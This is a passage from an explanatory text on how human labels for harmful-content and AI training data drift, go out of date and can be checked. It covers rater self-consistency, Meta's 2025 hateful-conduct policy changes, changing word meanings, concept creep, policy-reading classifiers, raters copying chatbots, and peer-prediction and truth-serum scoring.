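| Over a day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues call this gap the strongest predictor of agreement and recommend that all raters finish a batch within a short window, such as 48 hours. But the table doesn't show that the delay caused the disagreement. The average gap was under a day in the first two batches and over 20 days in the last, so the bottom row consists mostly of tweets from later batches. By then the students had tests and assignments, and two of them were giving longer and longer runs of the same label.

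The top row is also odd, because three people could hardly label each of 901 tweets within a minute of one another unless they were working in step, perhaps in the same room. The software hid their labels from one another, but they could still have talked. If standards drifted apart steadily with time, agreement should be lower after several hours than after several minutes, yet kappa is 0.80 in both rows. A better test would assign the delays at random within each batch.

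Rushing doesn't seem to explain why the students came to agree less. They sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but mostly early on, while agreement was still high. They also spent no less time on tweets they disagreed about than on those they agreed about.

Agreement also misses any shift that the raters share, just as it misses a shared bias.

### Hidden repeats

A team can detect a shift directly by showing raters old items again, mixed in with new ones, without telling them which are repeats. Suppose the foster carer relabels 60 answers this way and changes 15 of her labels. Her self-consistency is 75 per cent, but the team needs to look at the direction of the changes to judge whether her boundary has moved. If eight go from acceptable to harmful and seven go the other way, she is probably just wavering. If 12 become harmful and three become acceptable, her boundary has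 probably moved, because 15 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven only about 3.5 per cent of the time.

When a team asks a rater to relabel earlier answers to check whether her standards have moved, it must choose those answers without looking at her first labels. If it repeats only answers she called acceptable, every change will be towards harmful, even if she is only labelling inconsistently and her standards haven't moved.

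Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) published such a check for an unusually subjective label in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*. (NLP, or natural language processing, is the study of how computers handle language.) Two of the researchers read 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in research papers and marked each as annoying or legitimate, without knowing which paper it came from. They worked in two batches on different days. In each batch, the software showed 40 of the early items again later, under new identifiers.

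The first rater gave 61 of the 80 repeats the same label as before, and the second gave 67 the same label. The first changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, and the second changed two to "annoying" and none away from it. The repeats therefore showed no clear sign of drift.

But the second rater had called 5.6 per cent of the uses in papers from 2026 annoying in the first batch, and 10.0 per cent in the second. The repeated items couldn't reveal this, because each was in the same batch as its original. The increase may be partly chance. Still, to check whether a rater's standard has changed between batches, a team has to repeat some items from the earlier batch in the later one.

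Zamaraeva and colleagues also guarded against a change in the mix of papers, which they knew from Levari and colleagues' work could shift the raters' standards. They wanted mostly recent papers in the second batch but kept some from 2019, which hardly ever annoyed either rater.

### Anchor items and memory

Fixed anchor items extend the check over a whole project. The team sets aside a few items, which every rater relabels at the start of each batch. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend this as an early warning but haven't tested it. Suppose the foster carer marks six of 20 anchors as harmful in week one, eight in week three and 11 in week six. The team can see roughly when her boundary moved, and can check the other raters' anchor labels to see whether theirs moved too. Most anchors should be borderline, because raters will mark clear cases, such as instructions for a beating, as harmful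 every week.

Both methods work only if raters judge the item afresh. If the foster carer remembers how she labelled the smacking answer, she may repeat that label to be consistent, even though she would now call a similar new answer harmful. The check then measures her memory and misses the drift in her standards. The problem is worse with anchors, because she sees them in every batch.

A longer gap between ratings helps keep raters from remembering their earlier scores. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), raters scored texts from 0 for fully objective to 100 for fully subjective, and two of them scored 250 of the texts again after four months. They recognised a few texts but said they couldn't remember their scores. One also suspected that after several subjective texts in a row, the next one had seemed more objective. Levari and colleagues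 would predict a shift in that direction, and it means that a repeated text can get a different score simply because different texts came before it.

The two raters' new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, but at only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores. The raters may have moved towards a shared standard. But Gailit and colleagues had picked 220 of the texts because the first scores conflicted sharply. Some of those conflicts were probably accidental, and would tend to disappear when the texts were rated again even if nobody's standard had changed.

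When a rater repeats a task after a very long gap, many things besides their standards may have changed. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and labelled each episode's function, then repeated the work after five weeks to ten months. Kappa between the expert's earlier and later labels was only 0.17 to 0.29, even though the expert had devised the categories. Memory can't have raised agreement much after such gaps, but the figures don't show when the labels changed or why.

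A team can reduce the problem by keeping a large stock of anchors and showing each one to a rater only two or three times, several weeks apart. It can also ask raters at the end which items they recognised. If the foster carer's labels stayed the same on the anchors she recognised but moved towards "harmful" on the others, she was probably repeating labels she remembered, which hid the drift.

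## What happens when the definition, the language or the society changes?

Labels can go out of date even if every rater keeps exactly the same standards. Suppose a team labelled the answer with the light smack as acceptable in 2021, under guidelines that defined harmful advice as advice "likely to injure someone". Three kinds of change could put that label in doubt:

- The team rewrites the definition to include all physical punishment. The label was right under the old rule and is wrong under the new one.
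- A word changes meaning. If parents start using "time out" as a code for hitting, the labels on old answers about time out remain right, but they are a bad guide to new answers with the same words.
- People's views change. Raters who follow the 2021 guidelines today might call the answer harmful, but the old label still records what raters thought in 2021.

When the definition changes, relabelling old answers is enough. When the use of a word changes, the team needs new examples. When people's views change, the team has to decide which year's opinion the chatbot should follow.

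### Meta's new rules of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads replaced its older hate speech policy. The change log shows the wording before and after, so readers can work out whether a post labelled as a violation under the old policy would still break the rules. In the policy, Tier 1 covers the most severe violations.

| Statement in the post | Before | After | Old "violating" label |
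| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A protected group does not exist | Banned, Tier 1 | Ban deleted | No longer matches |
| Gay people are mentally ill | Banned, Tier 2 | Expressly allowed | No longer matches |
| An ethnic group is mentally ill | Banned, Tier 2 | Banned, Tier 2 | Still matches |
| All members of a religion are thieves | Banned, Tier 1 | Banned, Tier 2 | Matches, but the tier is wrong |
| Black people are like farm equipment | Banned, Tier 1, as a comparison with objects | Banned, Tier 1, as a harmful stereotype | Matches, under another heading |
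| "I hate" followed by a protected group | Banned, Tier 2 | Example deleted | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because the policy's introduction still bans expressions of contempt, though the list of examples no longer includes "I hate".

A team that threw out every label under a deleted line would lose many that are still correct. Meta moved the farm equipment comparison to another rule and still bans allegations of "basic criminality" in Tier 2, although *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) lists the comparison and the rule about criminals among the prohibitions that Meta dropped. Nearly all the old "acceptable" labels still stand, since the rewrite mostly narrowed what the rules prohibit.

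The public text is also only a summary. The Independent reports that moderators apply far more detailed rules, which Meta usually keeps secret. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, gives an example in *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025). Before January 2025, the published policy allowed people to call for gender-based exclusion only from health and support groups, but Meta's internal guidance also told reviewers to allow calls for exclusion from sports. Labels that reviewers gave such posts in 2024 may therefore match the 2025 policy better than the one published at the time.

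The Board also judged two video posts under both versions of the policy. One showed a woman confronting a transgender woman in a women's bathroom, and the other showed a transgender girl winning a race. Every member agreed that neither post broke the new hateful conduct rules, but a minority thought both broke the old ones. The new rules therefore removed the disagreement without anyone having to change their view of the posts. Meta applies its current rules to everything on its platforms, however old, so a post from 2019 needs a label under the 2025 rules too.

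### Converting old labels or dropping them

Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems*, use the term "annotation drift" for changes in how people label data. They interviewed about three dozen practitioners, who described gradual drift as team members came and went, and abrupt shifts when a team changed its procedure. Côté and colleagues advise teams to define how to convert old labels to the new standard. One interviewee's team had not done so and lost a lot of data.

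Old labels are easy to convert if they are detailed enough. If a post is labelled "insult, mental illness, target: sexual orientation", a program can look up the new Meta policy's rule for that combination. If the label is only "hate speech: yes", somebody has to read the post again or drop it.

Changing a definition can mean rereading many items. For *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu and labelled each at one of four levels of risk. After a policy change, 10,000 of the posts had a different label. The researchers built the dataset to test how systems adapt to new policies, so a typical policy change may affect fewer than one in five labels.

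Old labels can also be correct answers to a question that the team no longer asks. Whether a comment is offensive is a different question from whether a moderator should remove it. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (Ye, Sikka and colleagues, 2023) found that about 72 per cent of a hand-checked sample of removed Reddit comments were not offensive. One expressed disappointment with a games console. A classifier trained on offensiveness labels scored 79 out of 100 at finding offensive Reddit comments, but only 48 at predicting removals. That drop exaggerates the mismatch and is weaker evidence of it than the hand-checked sample, because even classifiers trained on moderators' own decisions scored only about 50. Moderators removed fewer than 2 per cent of the comments, which makes removals hard to predict from any labels.

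### Words that change meaning

In Britain, "gammon" is a kind of ham, and in the 2010s it also became an insult for red-faced, usually older, white men with right-wing views. Suppose someone wrote "too much gammon in this pub" in 2005, and a rater labelled it harmless. The same sentence in 2019 could be an insult to the customers. Changing the old label to "hateful" would be a mistake, since the writer meant the food. A classifier trained on these labels needs examples of both senses, with enough context to tell them apart.

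In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) compiled a list of 19 English words, such as "snowflake" and "ratchet", that have kept a harmless sense and gained a derogatory one. They started with 21,263 entries from existing lists of abusive words. Filters based on dictionary definitions and on word counts in old newspapers and modern posts left 2,503. A small language model, given only the definitions, then picked out 522 words with both an offensive and an inoffensive sense. Two larger models judged each of these words twice, once in the role of an early twentieth-century linguist and once in the role of a modern one. The researchers kept words that were judged differently in the two roles, and checked the remaining 23 by hand.

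The list is useful for testing whether a filter mistakes a word in a weather report for an insult, but it is a poor guide to how often words change meaning. Repeated runs of the same model shared only about 20 per cent of their candidates, and every word on the list moved from neutral to derogatory. Franzese and colleagues attribute this one-way pattern to their sources, because old newspapers seldom printed abuse. That may also be why the list includes "swine", which has been an insult for centuries.

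In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested how well 20 language models, including the now several-generations-old GPT-4o, cope with changing language. The first experiment used Reddit posts from each year between 2017 and 2022. Most models got worse at finding hateful posts, and GPT-4o's F1 score on these fell from 0.76 to 0.60. The researchers suggest that models rely on older associations, such as gammon with ham.

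But the mix of posts also changed. One model labelled everything non-hateful, and its scores imply that the share of hateful posts fell from about 50 per cent in 2017 to 29 per cent in 2022. F1 falls when hateful posts become rarer, because false alarms make up more of the posts a model flags. GPT-4o's 2017 scores imply that it caught about 81 per cent of hateful posts and wrongly flagged about 31 per cent of the others. If those rates had stayed the same in 2022, the new mix alone would have lowered its F1 to 0.63, so changing language can explain little of its decline.

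The second experiment avoids this problem by changing one word at a time. It used 341 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, and one sentence in each pair contained a recent coinage such as "doomscrolling". Six of the 20 models labelled the two sentences differently in more than 10 per cent of the pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 9 per cent. These differences are errors, since the new word didn't make a sentence more or less hateful.

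Di Bonaventura and colleagues then compared the models' rankings in these experiments with their rankings on four static benchmarks, which are fixed test sets that don't account for time. Seven of the eight correlations were negative, between −0.31 and −0.07, and the other was 0.19. They conclude that static benchmarks are unreliable predictors over time, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests, because all eight 90 per cent confidence intervals include zero and several extend above 0.2. The average correlation between the static benchmarks was 0.36, but with only 20 models, the interval for even a single correlation of that size would just include zero. The results give no reason to trust an old benchmark to predict performance on new language, but they don't show that good scores on it predict bad ones later.

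When a language model is the judge, explaining a new word to it may be enough. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), Alloula, Licini and colleagues tested 13 AI judges on 194 prompts that mentioned slang or events from after July 2024. A short explanation of the new term raised their F1 scores by an average of 0.06, or about 10 per cent.

### Concept creep

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that psychology's concepts of harm had widened over recent decades, and called this "concept creep". His examples were abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. A concept can widen to include new kinds of behaviour, as when researchers extended "bullying" from schoolchildren to adults at work. It can also widen to include milder behaviour, as when researchers stopped requiring that bullying be repeated.

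Haslam based the argument on changes in psychologists' definitions and research. Later studies analysed large collections of text. Di Bonaventura and colleagues cite one of these, by Vylomova and Haslam in 2021, as evidence that harm-related concepts have broadened over the past 50 years. Text analysis is indirect evidence about moral judgment, because a word can spread to new contexts without anyone condemning milder acts. It also doesn't always support the theory. In 2023 Xiao, Haslam and colleagues predicted that the words used near "anxiety" and "depression" had become milder since 1970, but found that they had become more severe.

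Critics also object that "creep" makes the change sound like a mistake. Counting emotional cruelty as abuse may reflect a discovery about what hurts children. Haslam accepted that such changes are often well motivated, but warned that they could lead people to treat everyday experience as a disorder. People may also widen a category because examples of it have become rarer, an effect that Levari and colleagues found with dots and faces.

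If concepts of harm are widening, labels can change even when the wording of the guidelines doesn't, because raters read a word like "abusive" more broadly. But a rise in harmful labels doesn't prove that concepts have widened. Suppose 30 per cent of a team's raters in 2021 thought all smacking was harmful, and the team then switched to another recruitment firm, where 60 per cent of raters thought so. The share of raters who labelled an answer about smacking as harmful would double, though nobody had changed their mind. This is a realistic risk. McGrath, Haslam and colleagues found in 2019 that Americans with broader concepts of harm tended to be more liberal, so hiring more liberal raters could look like concept creep.

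### Separating the causes

Suppose a chatbot company's archive shows that raters called 20 per cent of parenting answers harmful in 2021 and 40 per cent in 2026. The answers, guidelines and raters have all changed in the meantime, and perhaps society has too. The archive alone can't show how much each contributed, but a relabelling study can separate most of the causes:

1. The team draws 1,000 answers at random from each year and hides the dates.
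2. Its current raters label all 2,000 under the 2021 guidelines and again under the 2026 ones. The team splits the raters at random between the two versions, so that nobody carries one rule over to the other.
3. A second pool labels the 2021 answers under the 2021 guidelines. The team recruits these people through the same channels as the 2021 raters and matches them on country, age and education. It doesn't match them on opinions, because it wants to know whether opinions have changed.

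The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Answers from | Guidelines from | Raters | Labelled harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 2021 | Original raters, in 2021 | 20% |
| 2021 | 2021 | Second pool, in 2026 | 22% |
| 2021 | 2021 | Current raters | 27% |
| 2026 | 2021 | Current raters | 31% |
| 2021 | 2026 | Current raters | 36% |
| 2026 | 2026 | Current raters | 40% |

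The new guidelines add 9 percentage points to the share of answers rated harmful, raising it from 27% to 36% for the old answers and from 31% to 40% for the new ones. The change in the answers adds 4 points. The company's new way of recruiting raters accounts for another 5, because the share of old answers rated harmful is 5 points higher among current raters than in the second pool. That leaves 2 of the original 20 points for a change in society.

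Even those 2 points, or 20 answers in 1,000, are uncertain. If the second pool and the original raters disagreed about 150 answers, chance alone would produce an imbalance that large roughly one time in eight. The 2 points could also come from words that people now read differently, or from some trait on which the team didn't match the pools. In a real study, the effects may not simply add together. If the new guidelines raised the figure by 9 points for old answers but 15 for new ones, no single number would describe their effect.

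### Keeping old labels usable

A team can make such studies possible by storing each label with its date, the version of the guidelines, the rater pool, and the rule or reason behind it. The stored guidelines should include internal instructions, or the team will make the mistake that is easy to make with Meta's public text.

When a rule changes, the team can relabel only the items near the changed boundary. Suppose it has 100,000 labels, of which 8,000 are "violating", and 1,500 of those are recorded under a rule that has changed. Raters need to reread the 1,500 and should also check a random sample of the rest, in case the change affects those labels too. If none of 500 sampled labels needs correcting, the share of outdated labels among the rest is probably below 0.6 per cent.

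If nobody recorded the rule behind each label, software can help find the items worth rereading. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) uses a classifier's internal state to estimate how likely each of its verdicts is to conflict with a written policy, and reverses those that are probably wrong. A team could instead send the items with suspect verdicts to raters. The method needs access to that internal state, which many commercial services don't provide.

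Lu and colleagues built a system that keeps its labels outside the model. It stores up to 40,000 past cases, compares each new post with the 16 most similar ones, and labels the post by a vote among those that are similar enough. After a policy change, staff can update the labels of the stored cases without retraining the model, but somebody still has to decide which cases the new policy affects.

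### Classifiers that read the policy

Another approach is to give the classifier the written policy along with each item. OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. A developer who wants to ban advice about smacking can add a sentence to the policy instead of collecting new training labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models to developers who lack enough examples to train a classifier for each risk, or who care more about high-quality labels with explanations than about speed.

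OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which a model had to apply several policies to a text at once, and scored only if it got all of them right. The larger model succeeded on 46.3 per cent of texts, compared with 32.5 per cent for the general model it came from. A model can score this low and still be right about most individual policies. With five policies, a model that got each one right 86 per cent of the time would get all five right about 47 per cent of the time, if its errors were independent. OpenAI also tested the models on labels it had published in 2022, but first had to adapt one of its current policies because the policy had changed since then.

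OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than models that reason about a policy, and that these models are slow and expensive to run on all of a platform's content. It therefore uses smaller classifiers to choose which content its own internal version should examine.

A more basic doubt is whether such models follow the policy or an idea of harm they learned in training. When the two agree, an accuracy score doesn't show which one a model is using. Alloula and colleagues gave their 13 judges altered definitions, one of which made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. More than 15 per cent of the verdicts should have changed, but only about 5 per cent did. The judges did about as well with no definition as with the ordinary one. They followed the altered rules more than twice as well when the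 researchers called the categories "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe". The judges evidently understood the rules to some extent, but their safety training interfered with applying them.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) examined how moderation systems treat slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed, and found that explicit definitions changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. In *CourtGuard* (2026), the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model applied Wikipedia's vandalism policy with 90 per cent accuracy, only four points more than the general model it came from.

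Training may help models adapt when a policy changes. *SingGuard* (2026) includes counterfactual labels in its training data, which show how the right label depends on the policy in force. *BabelSafe* (2026) reports that its model did equally well on rules from the first and second stages of training, with an F1 score of 0.97 on simple queries for both. The model hadn't forgotten the older rules, but because it had trained on both sets, the result doesn't show how it would handle a new rule or one that reverses an old rule.

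To test whether a classifier responds to a policy change, a team can run it twice on the items it relabelled near the changed boundary, once with each version of the policy, and count how many of the verdicts that should change do. A classifier that didn't respond to the change could still score well on the whole dataset, because most items get the same label under both versions.

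## How can labels be checked when there is no answer key?

When a rater marks the smacking answer as harmless, the label looks the same whether she weighed the advice, clicked without reading it or asked a chatbot. To catch careless work, teams commonly mix in questions whose answers they already know, often called golden questions. They also add attention checks, which tell the rater to pick a particular option to prove that she is reading, and look for people who finish implausibly fast.

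### Known answers and attention checks

Attention checks are easy to run, and they test whether raters follow an instruction, which doesn't depend on their values. For the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues made 9.4 per cent of the practice tasks attention checks and removed anyone who failed two. In all, they removed more than 350 people for failing several quality checks. The reasons included repeatedly pasting in the same feedback and apparently using AI.

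Passing an attention check shows only that the rater read the instruction. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), raters labelled German TikTok comments by whether they were about immigrants and, if so, whether they portrayed them negatively. One candidate passed the attention checks but hardly agreed with the others on the second question (an average kappa of 0.13), so the researchers excluded that person. The candidate may have misunderstood the question or had a different idea of what counts as negative. The six remaining raters still split four to two over one comment.

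Known-answer questions test judgment, but on a contested item like the light smack they penalise honest dissent, just as a screening test does. The team should therefore use only clear cases. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes a way to find comparisons in which the better answer is highly certain. But a good score on clear cases doesn't show how carefully someone treats doubtful ones, and raters who compare notes can learn which questions to be careful with. The mix of answers also matters, because if 18 of 20 known answers are "harmless", a person who always clicks "harmless" scores 90 per cent.

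Statistical filters have a similar weakness. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested common methods for removing spammers (people who answer without doing the task) from subjective labelling projects. Most methods were far better at finding people who clicked at random than at finding people who always gave the same answer. On subjective questions, spammers' labels are often less random than sincere raters' labels, the opposite of what the methods assume. Methods that were about equally good at finding spammers differed greatly in how many sincere dissenters they removed. With most methods, removing more raters narrowed the range of opinion without making spam detection more accurate.

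The right checks depend on what the labels are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, supplying evidence about a fact or a community's views, and exercising authority to decide a question on the public's behalf. Designers who want raters to extend their judgment can reasonably test them against the designers' own labels. Coyne advises against checking raters against known answers or each other when they report a community's views or exercise authority, because honest people will then differ. OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT raters suited the company's stated aim of matching the researchers' preferences, but the same test would invalidate a survey of parents' views on smacking.

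### Raters who use AI

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. One hundred of them had paid crowdworkers to write free text, and 44 of those had noticed AI-written responses. The share was 60 per cent among researchers with more than five years' experience, so some newer researchers may have missed them. But the figures may overstate the problem, because people who had met it were probably keener to take part. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

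Of the 44 who had noticed AI use, 28 mentioned an AI-like writing style as a sign and 28 mentioned very fast completion. Only five had used automatic detectors, and no detector is reliable in all cases. Thirteen took no action against the workers, and six kept the suspect responses in their data without treating them differently.

All this concerns written text, whereas a label is a single click and has no style. A team therefore has to rely on speed and on patterns across many labels. A speed check will miss a rater who asks a chatbot and waits half a minute before clicking. Raters could use AI more or less often for value labels than the 44 per cent figure for written text suggests.

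Cox spoke to three contractors working on OpenAI projects, two of whom said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor admitted using it and showed him what they said was their termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work. According to an internal document, the people who review raters' work should not use AI detectors, and should judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. They should also not explain their suspicions to the rater. This makes it harder for cheats to adapt, but it also leaves honest raters unable to defend themselves.

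Cox's fourth source, the contractor who described answering at random or deliberately choosing the worst output, had worked for various AI companies. Anonymous testimony can show that something happens, but not how often. The documents support the account of a ban on AI, and Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that it removes people as soon as it confirms AI use. The claim of sabotage rests on one person's word, and the article doesn't link it to a particular model. Another contractor said that "tons" of people have been caught among thousands, which is too vague to give a rate.

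The saboteur doubted that the sabotage made much difference. If honest raters pick the better answer 80 per cent of the time and one rater in 100 reverses every choice, the overall rate falls only to 79.4 per cent. But if the project collects just one label per comparison, no other rater's vote can correct the reversed labels.

### What does a human label still add?

Catching raters who copy an AI matters less if the AI's labels are just as good. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) argue in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that on many tasks they are. The researchers took one concept, such as negative campaigning or moral rhetoric, from each of 14 political science studies. Thirteen language models and the three researchers, all doctoral students in political science, then applied the same written rules to 100 texts per study. The researchers did no practice round and didn't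 discuss difficult cases.

In the seven studies where the coders agreed most, their average alpha with each other was 0.61, and all but the oldest model had alphas between 0.47 and 0.64 with the coders. In the other seven, the coders' average alpha was only 0.28, and the same models had alphas between 0.29 and 0.44 with them. The researchers also recruited 165 crowdworkers, who labelled 20 texts each and agreed with the coders less than the models did.

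In the first seven studies, models did worse on texts that the human coders disagreed about. They matched one coder's label about 89 per cent of the time when the other two coders agreed, and 66 per cent when they didn't. Nakamura and his co-authors blame ambiguity in the texts and rules for much of this. When they clarified the rules for one study, agreement between the coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models came close to that level.

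The comparison may slightly overstate how well the models did, because GPT-5.5 helped write the rules and was also one of the models tested. A larger limitation is that most of the tasks, such as recognising moral rhetoric in a speech, didn't require a value judgment. The models also matched three doctoral students at one university, which is weak evidence that they would match other groups, such as foster carers or Korean grandparents.

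Coyne's three roles help show where human labels are still needed. If a company has decided that all advice to hit a child is harmful, the labels only extend that decision, and a model can produce them if it applies the rule as consistently as people do. If the company wants to know how many parents accept a light smack, a model can only predict what parents would say, and someone has to ask parents to check the prediction. If the public is supposed to have a say, accurate labels aren't enough, because on Coyne's account raters have authority as a random or representative group. A model can't replace them, and neither can a self-selected crowd of hurried workers, though the workers' labels may still be useful evidence.

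Models can also help a team decide which texts people should label. By Nakamura and colleagues' measure, the models disagreed with one another about three times as much on texts the human coders disagreed on as on texts the coders labeled unanimously. It is sensible to send the texts on which models disagree to people, as long as the team also checks some on which all the models agree, in case they all make the same mistake.

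### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores raters by how their labels relate to other raters' labels, without an answer key. The first version, from 2005, required the team to know in advance how raters' judgments were correlated. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two ways to avoid this requirement. The team can ask raters to predict other people's answers as well as give their own, or it can give each rater several similar items.

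Simply paying raters to agree doesn't work when harm is rare, because they can agree by always clicking "harmless". In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh solved this for questions with two possible labels. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, explain their rule, which works like this for two raters, Ana and Ben:

1. The team picks an answer that both of them labelled. Ana gets 1 point if her label matches Ben's.
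2. The team picks a second answer that Ana labelled and a third that Ben labelled. Ana loses 1 point if those two labels match.

Neither rater knows which answers the team will use for which step. On average,

score = P(labels match on the same item) − P(labels match on unrelated items)

Let a be the share of answers that Ana calls harmful and b the share that Ben does. Their labels on unrelated items are independent, so they match with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). If Ana always clicks "harmless", a is 0 and this probability becomes 1 − b. On the same item, she matches Ben only when he says "harmless", which also has probability 1 − b. Her score is the difference between the two probabilities, so it is zero. The scheme pays raters according to the numerator of Cohen's kappa, which is observed agreement minus chance agreement.

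Suppose that when Ana and Ben read carefully, each calls 10 per cent of answers harmful, including 4 per cent that they both call harmful. They also agree that 84 per cent are harmless. The table shows how Ana fares if Ben reads carefully.

| What Ana does | Match, same item | Match, unrelated items | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads and labels honestly | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| Always clicks "harmless" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
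| Tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reads, then reverses every label | 0.12 | 0.18 | −0.06 |

If the team paid for agreement alone, Ana would earn more by never reading the items (0.90) than by reading them (0.88). Reading becomes worthwhile once the team subtracts the rate at which her labels match Ben's on unrelated items. Ana and Ben then earn nothing if they both always click "harmless", because they match every time on unrelated items too. A rater who sabotages the labels while the other labels honestly gets a negative score.

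The reward for honesty is small and noisy. Each item adds −1, 0 or 1, so with one random pairing per item, Ana would need to label nearly 300 items before her average was clearly above zero. For questions with more than two possible labels, Shnayder and colleagues count a pair of labels as a match if it occurs more often on the same item than on unrelated ones, so "harmful" and "borderline" might count as a match.

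The theory assumes that raters care only about their pay, but a saboteur or a campaigner also cares about what the model learns. According to Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, real people reported truthfully in some experiments but colluded on uninformative answers in another. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) describes an experiment in which people told the truth more often for a flat fee than for peer-prediction payments. However, the task took hardly any effort, so the participants had little reason to cheat for a flat fee, and nobody had told them that honesty could pay under peer prediction.

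### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, asks each person for an answer and for a guess at how everyone else will answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

score of an answer = log(actual share / average predicted share)

The average prediction is a geometric mean. If 30 per cent of raters call the smacking answer acceptable and the average prediction was 20 per cent, "acceptable" scores log(30/20), or 0.41 with natural logarithms. If the other 70 per cent call it harmful and the average prediction was 80 per cent, "harmful" scores log(70/80), or −0.13. The minority answer scores higher, which could not happen if the team rewarded the most popular answer.

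People have a reason to be honest under this scheme if they treat their own opinion as a clue to other people's. A rater who accepts smacking will tend to give a higher estimate of how many people accept it than an opponent would. She therefore expects the average prediction, which includes opponents' guesses, to be too low, and her honest answer to be surprisingly common. An opponent reasons the same way about "harmful". Each expects to do best by telling the truth, although one of them will be wrong.

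In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) tested the idea on claims they could check. They asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised. The researchers had made up a third of these items. In one group, participants knew that the third of them with the best truth-serum scores would win $25 each. In the control group, a random third won the same amount. The first group claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items but about as many of the real ones, even when the researchers also offered 10 cents for every item participants said they recognised.

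The instructions mentioned that an MIT professor had invented the method and that *Science* had published it, which may have scared some people into honesty. But in another experiment the researchers paid people by their scores without explaining the method, and false claims still fell as the survey went on, so the incentive evidently accounts for some of the effect. These experiments show that the incentive discourages bluffing, but they can't show that it makes moral judgments more careful, because a question about smacking has no invented item that would expose a false claim.

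The proof that the method rewards honesty assumes a large sample of people who start from the same beliefs and update them correctly, and Weaver and Prelec doubt that any real survey meets these conditions. The scores also depend on how visible a group is. If a loud campaign leads raters to predict that 40 per cent will accept smacking when only 30 per cent do, "acceptable" scores −0.29, even for raters who sincerely choose it. Asking for predictions adds work too, and Shnayder and colleagues consider people notoriously bad at reasoning about probabilities.

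### When raters share a chatbot

Suppose Ana and Ben both copy their labels from the same chatbot. Their labels match almost perfectly on the same item and much less on unrelated ones, so ordinary peer prediction gives them excellent scores. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a correction. The researchers label the items with an AI themselves, group the items by that label, and calculate the peer-prediction score within each group. Among the items the AI labeled harmless, a perfect copier always answers "harmless" and scores zero. Raters earn points only for agreeing on something the AI's label doesn't already reveal.

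The method can guarantee that raters cannot gain from any form of cheating only if the team's AI labels account for nearly everything that the cheating raters' AI labels have in common with one another and with the truth. This condition failed when the researchers tested it, because several answers from one model had more in common than the team's labels accounted for. A weaker condition requires that, once the team's AI label is known, two people's labels have more in common than a person's and an AI's, or two AIs'. This generally held if the team used the same model as the cheating raters, but it protects only against simple cheating, such as copying or guessing on some items, and not against raters who form a judgment and then blend it with the AI's.

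The researchers tested cheat detection on social media comments and on the MultiPref comparisons between AI answers. They replaced some of the raters with simulated cheats, who copied an AI's labels, guessed at random or usually gave the most common label. The table shows how often an honest rater scored higher than a cheat when the copiers used GPT-4. Chance would give 0.50.

| Labels | Plain agreement | Ordinary peer prediction | Corrected for the AI's label |
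| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hatefulness | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensiveness | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxicity | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The correction adds little for the social media labels but much more for preferences. It helps most when many raters copy similar models, while older methods do well when few raters copy or they use different models. The researchers had to treat all the original raters as honest, though some may have cheated. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and newer models match people more closely, as in Nakamura and colleagues' study. That would leave less human agreement for the method to detect.

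A rater who honestly agrees with the AI on every item also scores zero. The scores can't distinguish that rater from one who copies the AI's answers, so they are poor grounds for dismissing a rater.

### What the scores reward on contested questions

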